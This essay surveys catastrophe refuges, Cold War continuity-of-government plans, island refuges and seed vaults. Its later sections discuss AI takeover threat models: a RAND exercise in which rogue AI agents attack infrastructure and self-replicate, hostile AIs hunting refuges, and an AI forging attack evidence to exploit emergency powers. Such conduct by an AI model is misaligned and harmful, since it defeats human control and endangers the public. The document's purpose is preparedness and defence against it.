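A common rule of thumb in conservation genetics is that a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. This difference in time frame is one reason published minimums vary so much. In each generation, a population of effective size N loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety, or 1 percent at 50 and 0.1 percent at 500. A group that stayed at 50 for ten generations would still have about 90 percent of its original variety. The loss slows as the group grows, so a refuge needs room for its population to increase.

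The sex ratio matters too. With M men and F women who have children, the effective size is about

N = 4MF / (M + F)

A refuge with 75 men and 75 women has an effective population size of 150. One with 30 men and 120 women could have more babies at first, but its effective size would be only 96. Jebari advises against an unequal ratio because competition for partners could also cause conflict. Frozen fertilised eggs would add genetic variety cheaply, provided the freezer kept running and someone knew how to use them.

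Besides genetic problems, an isolated group could lose essential skills. An accident could kill its only doctor, and choosing occupants by lottery wouldn't reliably provide a second. Jebari proposes that all occupants practise gardening, medicine and mechanics, partly to prevent boredom. Turchin (2016), in *The Map of Shelters and Refuges from Global Risks*, instead proposes choosing about 100 healthy, highly educated people and training them to rebuild.

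### What happens to people shut in together

In 1991 eight people sealed themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona meant to produce their food and recycle their air. Jebari reports that the crew went short of food and oxygen and suffered from depression, factions and breakdowns in communication. The crew survived, but the complex couldn't support them without help, and the operators eventually had to pump in oxygen. Research there continues on a smaller scale. The University of Arizona's *Biosphere 2's SAM to become testing ground for next-generation space habitats* describes a sealed habitat, built around a 1987 test module, in which researchers measure and recycle air, water and food.

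Submarines are more reliable for a few months at a time. Their reactors power the equipment that makes oxygen and fresh water, so food usually limits how long a patrol can last. Turchin proposes converting retired nuclear submarines into refuges with trained crews and large food stores. Some submarines have reactors that can run for 20 years without refuelling, but the crew would run out of food or spare parts long before then.

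Winter crews at the South Pole normally go about eight months without a supply flight. In the Mars-500 experiment, volunteers spent 520 days on a simulated trip to Mars. These cases show that small groups can tolerate long confinement, but not that they can feed themselves, since they all relied on food from outside. The crews had also volunteered and knew roughly when they would leave. Jebari's draftees wouldn't have volunteered, and after a catastrophe they might believe that everyone they knew outside was dead.

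### Countries that close their borders

People on an island can isolate themselves without leaving their homes, families, farms or hospitals. Wilson (2017) notes that closing borders protected some islands and military bases during the 1918 influenza pandemic. American Samoa kept the disease out and had no influenza deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

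*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. It assessed them in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. A later ranking, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. The same three countries led, with 0.71 for Australia, 0.64 for New Zealand and 0.58 for Iceland.

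Covid-19 partly tested whether isolation protects islands. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, collected estimates of deaths up to January 2022. Australia lost about 11 people per 100,000, New Zealand 1.5 and Iceland 18, compared with 299 in the United States. But Trinidad and Tobago, also among the ten highest-rated islands, lost 340. Being an island helped much less if the virus got in and spread.

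The wider pattern supports closing borders. *No Place to Hide?* reports 65 excess deaths per 100,000 on islands, compared with 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 167 more. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. These are correlations, and many of the successful countries were also rich, well governed or remote.

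One of the two non-island places that Baum and Adams studied closely was Western Australia, a remote state of 2.7 million people that closed its border even to other Australians. By mid-January 2022 it had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales. Its mines kept exporting throughout. Baum and Adams call it an "open" refuge because it still traded with the outside, unlike a "closed" refuge, which has no outside contact. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, when most people had been vaccinated and omicron was already spreading there.

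China had recorded only 9 cases per 100,000 people by then, even though the pandemic began there and the country borders 14 others. The true rate was probably much higher. One model put it at about 1,400, still far below its estimate of nearly 99,000 for the United States. China kept cases low through mass testing and harsh lockdowns. After two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 residents. Then omicron arrived, and Shanghai's lockdown became so strict that people ran short of food. Baum and Adams concluded that an open refuge might not work against anything so contagious. China abandoned these measures at the end of 2022, and omicron infected most of the population within weeks.

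A deadlier disease might be easier to keep out because people would accept stricter rules, but a border would be harder to run if the people guarding it kept dying. Speed matters most with a disease that spreads silently, and Boyd and Wilson's 2020 ranking didn't account for how fast each country could shut its border. A disease that caused no symptoms for a year would have reached both Western Australia and China before anyone thought of closing their borders.

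### Islands in a nuclear winter

*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) assesses which islands could produce enough food with little sunlight, and whether their energy, industry and society could cope without trade. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu looked most resilient. The surrounding sea steadies their temperatures, and all except Iceland are in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states.

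Each has weaknesses. New Zealand might grow enough food, but it imports all its refined fuel and can't make many essential parts. Without diesel, farmers would harvest less and have trouble getting food to the cities. Boyd and Wilson warn in a summary of their work that a collapse in trade could cause islands to lose their industry even if nobody starved. Iceland is so far north that it would cool sharply. Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target.

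The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu grow more food than they need but have little industry. That is a drawback for preserving modern technology but matters much less for preventing extinction, since *No Place to Hide?* suggests that people there could maintain traditional ways of life. The rankings also partly reflect who did the research, because a small group wrote many of the papers and concentrated on Australia and New Zealand. Uruguay may be just as promising but has received little study.

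### Shelters with filtered air

The cheapest refuge is an inflatable plastic room inside a garage or barn. Horn's *Last Line of Defense* describes one for up to four people that would sell for $39,000, not including power or food. The room relies on pressurized air that passes through several fine filters in a row. It has to stand inside a building because a strong gust of wind could overcome that pressure.

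Horn wants the shelter to keep out mirror bacteria even if the air outside always held about 10 million microbes per cubic metre, as it does in the worst dust storms. Four people need, by a generous estimate, 160 cubic metres of air a day, so almost 600 billion microbes would reach the filters in a year. Horn assumes that a single one getting through could kill everybody inside. To keep the chance of that below 1 percent, the filters could let through no more than about one microbe in 100 trillion.

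The best evidence comes from the Los Alamos laboratory's tests of filters for plutonium dust. In series, the filters let through one particle in a trillion on average and one in 10 billion at worst. In a year of constant dust storms, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, the average rate would give about a 44 percent chance that at least one microbe got in, while the worst rate would let in about 58. Horn is fairly certain that the design can reach the higher standard, but cites no test in which it has.

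Letting people in and out is probably a bigger problem than filtering the air. The best protective suit Horn found lets in about one particle in 50,000, so anyone who goes outside needs thorough decontamination before coming back. Waste is also difficult, because the shelter has to expel up to 50 litres a day without letting anything flow back in. Water could come from an old aquifer. Food would cost about $1,200 per person each year, and power would come from the grid or from solar panels with a propane generator.

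The shelter is meant to keep people alive while others work out how to live outside again. Horn doesn't expect people to wait inside until the bacteria disappear, since that might never happen. One reader objected that the bacteria would threaten humanity mainly by destroying its food supply, which a shelter wouldn't protect.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as ~$10,000/person* (Benevolent_Rain, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, argued that mirror bacteria would probably spread slowly enough for governments to wait until the danger was clear before building many shelters. Governments would still need a tested design and suppliers ready to make it. Horn thinks a few hundred units might be enough to save the species. Adding more would help little until the shelters held enough skilled people to run a modern society.

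### What came of the projects since 2022

In August 2022 about 25 people met in Oxford for SHELTER Weekend. Becker (2022) had suggested in *Apply to join SHELTER Weekend this August* that the event might lead to a new organisation to build shelters. Money seemed available from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange.

By the end of the meeting, the participants had largely given up on the idea. Korhonen (2022) reported in *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* that reliably protecting even a small group from a disaster that would kill everyone else was probably infeasible. The participants preferred to strengthen important existing sites, such as vaccine factories, and to help isolated communities prepare if those communities wanted help. The main potential buyer disappeared when FTX collapsed that November.

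In *Biodefense Shelters*, another participant, vaniver, later called the weekend a "successful failure" because people investigated an option, found it had little value and mostly stopped spending on it. The essay's main argument is that the world already has refuges, so a new shelter would only add one more isolated group. An estimated 50 to 400 people live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean and violently reject contact. The Pitcairn Islands in the Pacific can support farming, and mutineers from the British ship HMS Bounty lived there for 18 years before outsiders found them. When vaniver asked the participants whether they would live in a shelter or move their families into one, nobody raised a hand.

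How much one more group helps depends on whether the existing groups could all die from the same cause. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving a disease that kills everyone else. The chance that all ten die is about 1 in 1,000, and an eleventh group lowers it to about 1 in 2,000. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the disease can reach and kill all ten in the same way. A shelter with a 50 percent chance of surviving that version would cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, about a hundred times the reduction from the eleventh group.

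Mirror bacteria could be such a disease. The essay assumes that a disease needs contact to spread and dies out once its hosts are gone, but bacteria living in soil and dust might reach North Sentinel without any visitor. A filtered shelter could then be the first refuge of its kind. The essay also accepts that people who understood modern knowledge might repopulate the Earth centuries or thousands of years sooner than a group that had always avoided outsiders.

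The only new idea vaniver liked was an island farm staffed by young people doing national service. They would follow strict quarantine rules, and staying for 19 months would mean spending a smaller share of their time in quarantine than crews replaced every year. An email to a lobbyist seems to have had no result.

Horn continued with support from charitable funds, gave up on large fortified designs and started a company to sell the plastic rooms. The first room was due to be built in early 2025. That February, another project, Survival Sanctuaries, was announced on the EA Forum.

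### Which AI-driven catastrophes each could survive

| | AI-assisted pathogen | Nuclear winter | Search by a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underground refuge** | Good chance if no infected crew has entered | Good chance while food and power last | Poor |
| **Island nation** | Good chance if it closes in time, unless the pathogen spreads through the environment | Best in the Southern Hemisphere | None, because its location is public |
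| **Submarine** | Good for a few months | Good for a few months | Hard to find until it needs food |
| **Filtered-air shelter** | Possible even if the outside air is contaminated | Poor without years of food | Poor |

People sheltering from a pathogen would struggle to know when to come out. A submarine crew that surfaced after three months could meet infected survivors, while islanders who grew their own food could wait for years. Only sealed places would help if the pathogen stayed in the environment. An AI could also use drones or boats to deliver a disease to islands that the disease would never have reached naturally.

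Islands have an advantage in a nuclear winter because they can keep producing food. An underground refuge could also survive one, but would probably hold a tiny share of the survivors. A filtered shelter would help little in a famine, and solar panels would produce less electricity under a darkened sky.

None of these refuges would likely survive a long search by a capable AI. Jebari wants the underground site to be a state secret, but with 150 draftees a year, about 3,000 former occupants would know about it after two decades. Its reactor would also give off heat, which Turchin warns could reveal a shelter's position. Submarines are harder to find, but sensors that could detect a country's missile submarines could also detect a refuge submarine. Korhonen's report lists a "nearly omniscient AI god" among the threats that shelters can't realistically protect against.

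In Turchin's list, refuges are useless against a hostile AI but might help in a war fought by large armies of killer robots with limited intelligence and little ability to copy themselves. Such robots would eventually run short of power and parts, so a group with several years of food might outlast them.

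## Cold War plans for the survival of government

A government can close borders, ration grain or hand out respirators only if it can still give orders. During the Cold War, the nuclear powers spent heavily to preserve this ability. They built bunkers, listed successors and drafted emergency orders. These preparations are the closest thing any state has to a rehearsed procedure for a catastrophe that kills its leaders or cuts them off.

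### Bunkers for leaders, shelters for the Swiss

The best-known American sites are inside mountains. *Mount Weather*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, traces the Virginia site back to a station that launched weather balloons and kites. In 1936 the Bureau of Mines bored an experimental tunnel there, which later became a refuge for the president, the Cabinet and the Supreme Court. Published figures for its floor area range from 200,000 to 600,000 square feet, which suggests that outsiders know little about it.

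Raven Rock, in Pennsylvania, dates from the early 1950s and serves as a backup Pentagon. Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, housed the officers who watched for incoming missiles. The government also had regional bunkers for the federal workers who would deal with the aftermath of an attack, including one near Dallas that is now an emergency-management office, according to KSAT's *Cold War era underground government facility in Denton*.

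Congress had a bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia about 250 miles from Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reports that it dated from 1958, cost $14 million and had room for 800 people, with separate halls for the House and Senate. One of its blast doors weighed more than 20 tons, according to Brookings, but the bunker couldn't survive a direct hit, so its safety depended on secrecy. The Washington Times revealed it on 29 May 1992, two days before the date of Ted Gup's longer article in The Washington Post's magazine. The government closed the bunker three years later, and hotel guests can now tour it, according to Time's *A Brief History of the Greenbrier Resort*.

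Britain put its wartime headquarters in an old stone quarry at Corsham, with room for about 4,000 officials. It also planned regional seats of government, so that regions could govern themselves if London were destroyed. In 1963 activists called Spies for Peace published details of these regional seats. By the late 1960s, British planners doubted that one big bunker would survive and switched to scattering small groups of ministers and officials around the country.

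The Soviet Union built deep shelters for its leaders in and around Moscow. In the 1980s it added Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the people who normally gave them.

Switzerland had no nuclear weapons and tried to protect everyone. A 1963 law made shelter places a normal part of new housing, which eventually gave the country room for its whole population. The largest shelter was a pair of motorway tunnels in Lucerne, meant for 20,000 people. When the authorities practised converting them in 1987, one of the blast doors wouldn't close properly. By contrast, the government bunkers at the Greenbrier and Corsham together had room for fewer than 5,000 people, in two countries with a combined population of more than 200 million.

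### Keeping somebody in charge

Under American law, the president's successors are, in order, the vice president, the Speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore and the members of the Cabinet. One bomb could kill them all if they were together, so in exercises called Nine Lives, which began under President Carter, officials practised sending possible successors to separate secret locations. If five successors each had an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one lived would be 97 percent, compared with 50 percent if all five sheltered together in a place with the same odds.

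A surviving successor then has to reach the armed forces and prove their identity, which presidents do with a card of codes they carry. The government also kept a flying command post in case an attack destroyed the ones on the ground, and Raven Rock has 38 communications systems.

Officials need to know their duties before an attack. The White House's *Executive Order 11490* (1969) combined many earlier orders and assigned planning duties to each federal department. The Agriculture Department, for instance, had to prepare to manage the food supply, but could carry out its plans only if Congress passed a law or the president issued an order. Thirty-five state constitutions still contain versions of a continuity clause that the federal government drafted during the Cold War. In Britain, each new prime minister handwrites letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if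 an attack has destroyed the government.

Under one alarming plan, eight officials in a bunker beneath a Maryland college building would have censored all American media and every communication entering or leaving the country. Until 1988, the Federal Reserve also stored several billion dollars in cash in a Virginia bunker so that people could keep buying and selling after a war.

### Warning time and secrecy

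A Soviet missile launched from land would have given about 25 minutes' warning, and one launched from a submarine only a few. The Greenbrier was about five hours from Washington by car, and members of Congress would have had to average 600 miles per hour to reach it in 25 minutes. The bunker's planners had assumed a much longer warning, which made more sense when bombers were the main threat.

Secrecy was a further obstacle, since most members of Congress didn't know the bunker existed. Deseret News reported that House Democrats held yearly retreats at the Greenbrier in the 1980s, and that few of them realised they might one day have to live underneath it. Space was also short. Policy staff took priority over press staff in an evacuation, according to a review of *Raven Rock*, Graff's history of these plans.

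The fullest public record of how a government might perform in a nuclear war comes from exercises in March 1982, which the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* reconstructs from declassified documents and press reports. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president. On the fourth day, a simulated Soviet attack killed the president in the White House. Richard Helms, a former CIA director playing the vice president, took over in the flying command post and ordered retaliation. Succession worked in the exercise, although the hotline to Moscow had already failed.

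Governing went less well. A CIA official who took part called the Nine Lives exercise "a hodgepodge of both realistic and implausible play" and doubted that about 30 people could run a world war and a country of 250 million. With simulated enemy bombers three hours away, the command post's staff had become absorbed in how to reconstitute Congress. A survivor with legal authority could still be a poor wartime leader. Health secretary Richard Schweiker, one of the designated successors, had trouble following the nuclear briefing even though he had served on the armed services committees of both houses. Another CIA official complained that intelligence reports had overwhelmed the person playing the president.

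The secret rehearsals continued in the 1980s, when Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld disappeared at least once a year with 40 to 60 federal officials and a Cabinet member to practise setting up a replacement government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The evolution of America's preemptive-strike policy*. In ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004), the writer James Mann says that neither the Constitution nor federal law authorised this way of creating a new presidency. If the public or the army had doubted the new president's legitimacy, the plan could have led to a struggle for power instead of establishing a government.

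### The plans in use on 11 September 2001

Nineteen years after that exercise, the government used parts of the system during the September 11 attacks. Government Executive's *Agencies implemented “armageddon” plan after 9/11 attacks* (2004) reports that White House adviser Richard Clarke later said every federal agency was ordered to staff an alternate headquarters outside Washington. Officials moved the Speaker of the House and several Cabinet secretaries out of the city.

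President Bush was in Florida and wanted to return to Washington, but his advisers persuaded him not to. The 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* (2004) says that Air Force One took off at 9:55 and turned west about fifteen minutes later. A reported threat to the plane was one of the morning's false alarms, caused by a misunderstanding in the White House Situation Room. Secret Service agents had hurried Cheney, by then vice president, into a tunnel under the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* describes how he turned on a television there and saw smoke pouring from the Pentagon. Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, went to the crash site but sent his deputy to safety.

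The response to the September 11 attacks shows that leaders can disperse within hours, and that some will refuse to go. It is weak evidence about how the plans would work in a harder test, because the attackers had no means of following up and the telephones mostly worked. There is also no proper public assessment. The 9/11 Commission was briefed on the continuity plans but investigated them only as far as it needed to understand what key officials did that day.

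The public gained more from civil defence, the programme of drills, sirens and local volunteers. Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, points out that its agencies and techniques also helped in floods, fires and hurricanes, though historians usually focus on its failure to protect people from nuclear attack. After the Cold War, those agencies and techniques became part of ordinary emergency management. Since 2011, federal policy has called for preparing for all hazards together, according to CNA's *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026).

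### Whether the bunkers made war less likely

An enemy gains less by killing a president if a successor can take over within minutes. A leader who trusts the succession can also wait to see whether a warning is real, instead of firing before the missiles land. The Reagan administration thought protecting presidential authority might deter a nuclear war as effectively as new weapons would. Some defenders of Perimeter similarly say it let Soviet leaders hold back, because someone would retaliate even if they died.

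Critics worried that bunkers looked like preparations to fight and survive a nuclear war. The Carter and Reagan administrations gave higher priority to targeting Soviet leaders and their shelters. The Soviet government, fearing a surprise attack, told its spies to watch for signs of one. American planners also saw that if they killed the Soviet leaders, there might be nobody left who could end the war.

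Both effects were probably real. The stabilising effect was weaker if the enemy doubted that successors could take command, and the 1982 exercises gave some reason for doubt. Swiss shelters were much less threatening because Switzerland had no missiles to launch at an enemy.

### RAND's robot insurgency

In 2025 RAND tested how officials might handle an attack by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

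The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both. Some measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense whoever was to blame.

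Three capabilities emerged as priorities:

- rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, to establish what was attacking and how to counter it
- more resilient critical infrastructure, with secure communications and backup systems
- a detailed response plan written before the crisis, including ways to find, track and shut down compromised machines

The players disagreed about what ordinary people should do. Some suggested a new kind of civil defence, in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment that the country needed.

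These wishes are not evidence that any of the capabilities would work. RAND's designers also decided how far the agents had spread by the second turn, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. It is more worrying that the players thought the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it.

### What carries over

A Cold War planner would have recognised much of what the players wanted. Deciding in advance who has authority would matter most, because a rogue AI could spread while officials argued. If an AI agent doubled its copies every six hours and had the hardware to run them, one copy would become 16 in a day and about 270 million in a week. Private companies own most of the equipment that a government would want to switch off. An order drafted beforehand could specify when they must disconnect a data centre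 or isolate a power station, and who would pay for the damage. The 1969 order only required departments to plan, so a new one would also have to authorise them to act.

Dispersal would also help, mainly against loss of contact rather than blast. *The Amber Book*, the UK government's crisis management manual, treats local responders as the basis of the response to an emergency of any size. A town whose officials already know how to keep water running and share out food can manage for a while without the capital. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also draws on civil defence, arguing that individuals, firms and local governments can all add to a country's resilience. Jackson is mostly concerned with frequent, moderately damaging AI accidents, for which local preparation is more suitable than bunkers.

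Paper and analogue equipment may be the most useful things to keep from these plans. A manual valve still works when the control software doesn't, and cash still works when electronic payments fail. Codes like those on the president's card have a new use now that AI can imitate a voice. If a governor gets a call ordering the power off, a code from a sealed envelope would be better proof of the caller's identity than a familiar voice. But someone has to print the lists, replace the codes and train people to turn the valves, and organisations tend to neglect equipment they never use.

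### Where the comparison fails

The Greenbrier bunker stayed secret for over three decades partly because so few people knew about it. A modern plan passes through email, contractors and shared drives, and an AI with access to government networks might read it before anyone used it. Even a plan that existed only on paper could leave traces in purchase and travel records. The safest measures are therefore those that work even if the attacker knows about them. For example, knowing that a pump has a hand crank doesn't help an AI stop anyone from turning it, unless the AI also controls robots or people nearby.

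Cold War planners feared that bombs would destroy their communications, but had less reason to fear that an enemy would take control of them. In one of RAND's exercises, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and data networks. Backups could be compromised too. A spare control system that runs the same software has the same flaws, and one that copies its data from the main system every night may copy the intruder as well. Switching off infected networks might also stop hospitals and food deliveries.

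There may be no clear moment to activate a plan. Satellites detect missile launches, but an AI could slip out of control over months. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works on loss of control and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It found that some definitions of loss of control include failures already happening, while others seem to require a superintelligence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. A low threshold would cause expensive false alarms, and after a few, officials might ignore a real one. If people hand over power to AI gradually and willingly, there may never be an alarm.

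An AI, or a human faction using one, could exploit emergency powers by forging convincing evidence of an attack. Leaders might then scatter, suspend normal checks and obey whoever seemed to hold authority. Drafting such powers openly, with limits and an expiry date, would lower this risk and avoid Mann's objection that the old plan had no basis in law.

### Government plans for losing control of AI

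China was the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site that has called for Australia to write its own plan. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among its concerns. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that a Chinese standards committee's AI safety framework covers loss of control, and that China has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s. Officials can build on these measures, but listing a danger in a national plan does not establish which networks to disconnect.

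*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already urged the US government to prepare for loss of control, using methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. The RAND players' verdict a year later suggests that such proposals had had little effect. In broader resilience work, the UK Government (2026) reported that it had introduced five chief resilience officers and would review the law behind its crisis response. Such officers could help in an AI emergency, since a long power cut causes many of the same problems whatever started it.

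As recently as May 2026, Gruetzemacher found very little work on what to do once an AI was already operating outside human control. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. These steps are modest, but the 1982 exercises showed that much can go wrong even with a detailed plan and well-briefed players.

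One country's plan also wouldn't be enough against an AI running in many countries. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch. In all four of RAND's exercises, players wanted a channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is an obvious model, but each government would need a way to check that messages really came from the other.

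## Seed and knowledge vaults, and recovery after a collapse

If a government's plans and power grid both failed, survivors would have to farm and rebuild with whatever seeds and knowledge were left. Several organisations store seeds or records in places meant to survive a disaster. The best known of these places is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic island.

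### How the seed vault works

The vault is a backup for other collections. About 1,750 gene banks worldwide keep crop seeds, mostly for plant breeders and researchers. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (Asdal and Guarino, 2018) explains that any gene bank that shares its seeds can store duplicates in Svalbard for free. Norway owns the building, but each gene bank still owns the seeds it deposits, and nobody else can withdraw them.

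A 100-metre tunnel leads to three caverns with room for 4.5 million samples. The surrounding permafrost is at −3 to −4°C, and refrigeration keeps the caverns at −18°C. In June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). An October delivery added more than 16,000, including 773 in Ukraine's first deposit since 2022 (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026). The collection still has gaps, and Asdal and Guarino cite a review from about 2013 which found that the vault held duplicates of only a third of the world's distinct samples of 156 crop groups, with China and India underrepresented.

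### How long the seeds last

Even frozen seeds die eventually. Researchers compare storage conditions by half-life, the time a batch takes to lose half of its original ability to germinate. Solberg, Yndgaard and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Storage and Longevity of Orthodox Seeds*, report a median half-life of 83 years for crops in a Bulgarian gene bank at −18°C, compared with about 7 years at room temperature. The Bulgarian figure for wheat was 847 years, a very long extrapolation from less than 30 years of storage. The team also found that a standard prediction formula overestimated how many seeds would germinate in long-term tests.

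NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that runs the vault's daily operations, has started a better test. It has placed seeds of 14 crops in the vault and will check some of them every ten years from 2030 to 2120.

After a collapse, the vault's refrigeration would probably stop. An experiment begun in 1986 shows roughly how the seeds would then fare. Researchers put sealed seeds in an abandoned Svalbard coal mine, where the rock stays at −3.5°C without power. *Seed Germination after 30 Years Storage in Permafrost* (Solberg, Brodal and colleagues, 2020) reports that median germination fell from 92 to 80 percent over thirty years. Cucumber and onion hardly changed, while the two rye samples fell to 29 and 48 percent. Survivors would therefore have decades to retrieve viable seeds of most crops. However, the team had dried these seeds more than gene banks usually do, so the vault's seeds might age faster.

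Gene banks are supposed to send fresh seed before the old samples die. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* says this task will be crucial in the coming years, because the oldest deposits date from 2008. If the gene banks had collapsed too, nobody would replace the old samples.

### Water in the tunnel

In October 2016, heavy rain sent water into the entrance tunnel of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. The water never reached the seeds, but the leak was embarrassing for a facility known as the "doomsday vault". The ministry said in *Water intrusion at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (2017) that pumps would run around the clock to remove any more water until engineers had fixed the problem.

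Engineers at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault dug drainage ditches, moved equipment that gave off heat, and planned a watertight concrete tunnel for 2019 (the vault's *Towards a watertight access tunnel*). In a collapse, ditches and concrete would protect the vault much better than pumps, because they need no electricity. But permafrost is still the vault's only backup cooling, and it is becoming less reliable as the Arctic warms.

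### The Syrian withdrawals

The Svalbard vault has had one large test. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main seed collection near Aleppo, Syria. The collection included thousands of wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentils and other crops. By the time war forced out the last staff in 2014, ICARDA had sent 116,476 samples there, about 80 percent of the collection.

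ICARDA withdrew all the seeds it had stored in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in three shipments, in 2015, 2017 and 2019, to rebuild its collection in Lebanon and Morocco. Staff sowed the first 38,073 samples in November 2015 and harvested many of them the next year. In 2017 they returned fresh seed from more than 20,000 samples to the vault, according to the vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*.

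The vault did what its founders intended, but ICARDA also had the help of experienced staff from Aleppo, money from donors, and aircraft to carry the boxes. *Saving Syria's seed bank* (Kawabata, 2020) reports that regrowing seeds on this scale takes irrigation, threshing, health tests, drying, packing and storage. Even at 30,000 samples a year, restoring the whole collection could take until 2030 or later, according to Kawabata.

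Wars and floods threaten other gene banks. A 2011 flood at Thailand's national gene bank destroyed some of its 20,000 unique rice samples, according to *Genebanks at Risk*. The vault's website, as quoted in My Modern Met's *The Doomsday Vault Is Opening Its Doors*, says the vault is much more valuable as a backup for individual collections than in a global catastrophe.

### What survivors would have to do

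Survivors would first have to reach the seed vault in Svalbard. Heritage Futures' *What does Doomsday look like?* asks who would be able to travel there, open it and organise the planting. Without aircraft, they would need a ship, fuel and a crew who could navigate Arctic waters.

Survivors would also need several harvests before they could eat much. The packets in NordGen's longevity experiment hold 400 seeds each, according to Crop Trust's *Launch of Svalbard's 100-Year Seed Experiment*. A packet of wheat that size weighs about 16 grams. If each seed produced thirty more and the survivors replanted everything, their fourth harvest would be about 13 tonnes, enough to feed 58 people for a year if they saved none for planting. If they replanted it all instead, the fifth would feed about 1,700.

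Survivors could start with more packets of seed. The vault had over 150,000 wheat samples in 2018, which at 400 seeds each would weigh about 2.4 tonnes. But a barn with 10 tonnes of seed wheat would hold about four times as much, probably of a variety suited to the local soil. Many of the vault's samples are old varieties or wild relatives that breeders value for a single trait, such as resistance to a disease. Survivors without an experienced farmer might not know which to plant, or when.

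The regional seed kits that researchers have proposed for a nuclear winter would be much more useful than the vault in the first years. The vault could matter later, perhaps decades after a collapse, if a disease attacked the few varieties people were still growing and somebody could sail north for others.

### Film, ceramic and nickel

Stored seeds are much less useful if nobody knows what they are, so NordGen attaches strips of film printed with data about the samples to the seed boxes. Other projects record human knowledge more generally, using several different materials.

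The Arctic World Archive, which opened in 2017 in a disused mine near the seed vault, stores data on photographic film. In 2020 the software company GitHub deposited 21 terabytes of code there. Memory of Mankind, which the Austrian ceramicist Martin Kunze started in a salt mine at Hallstatt, prints text and pictures on ceramic tablets. Contributors receive a small token with a map of the site, so that someone in the distant future might find it.

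The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk is a handheld nickel disc with about 13,000 microscopic pages on more than 1,500 languages. People could use it to help decipher other records, but not to learn farming. The Arch Mission Foundation put a much larger nickel library on an Israeli spacecraft that crashed into the Moon in 2019. The discs may have survived, but people could fetch them only after rebuilding an advanced civilisation.

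| Store | Medium | Hoped-for lifetime | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic World Archive | Photographic film | 500 years or more | Light and a lens for printed text; a scanner and computer for data |
| Memory of Mankind | Ceramic | Up to a million years | Good eyesight, or a magnifying glass for the smallest text |
| Rosetta Disk | Nickel | Thousands of years | A microscope |
| Lunar library | Nickel | Millions of years or more | A spacecraft and a microscope, plus a computer for most of it |
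| Printed manual | Paper | Decades to centuries, if dry | The ability to read its language |
| Offline language model | Computer drive | Years to decades | A working computer and electricity |

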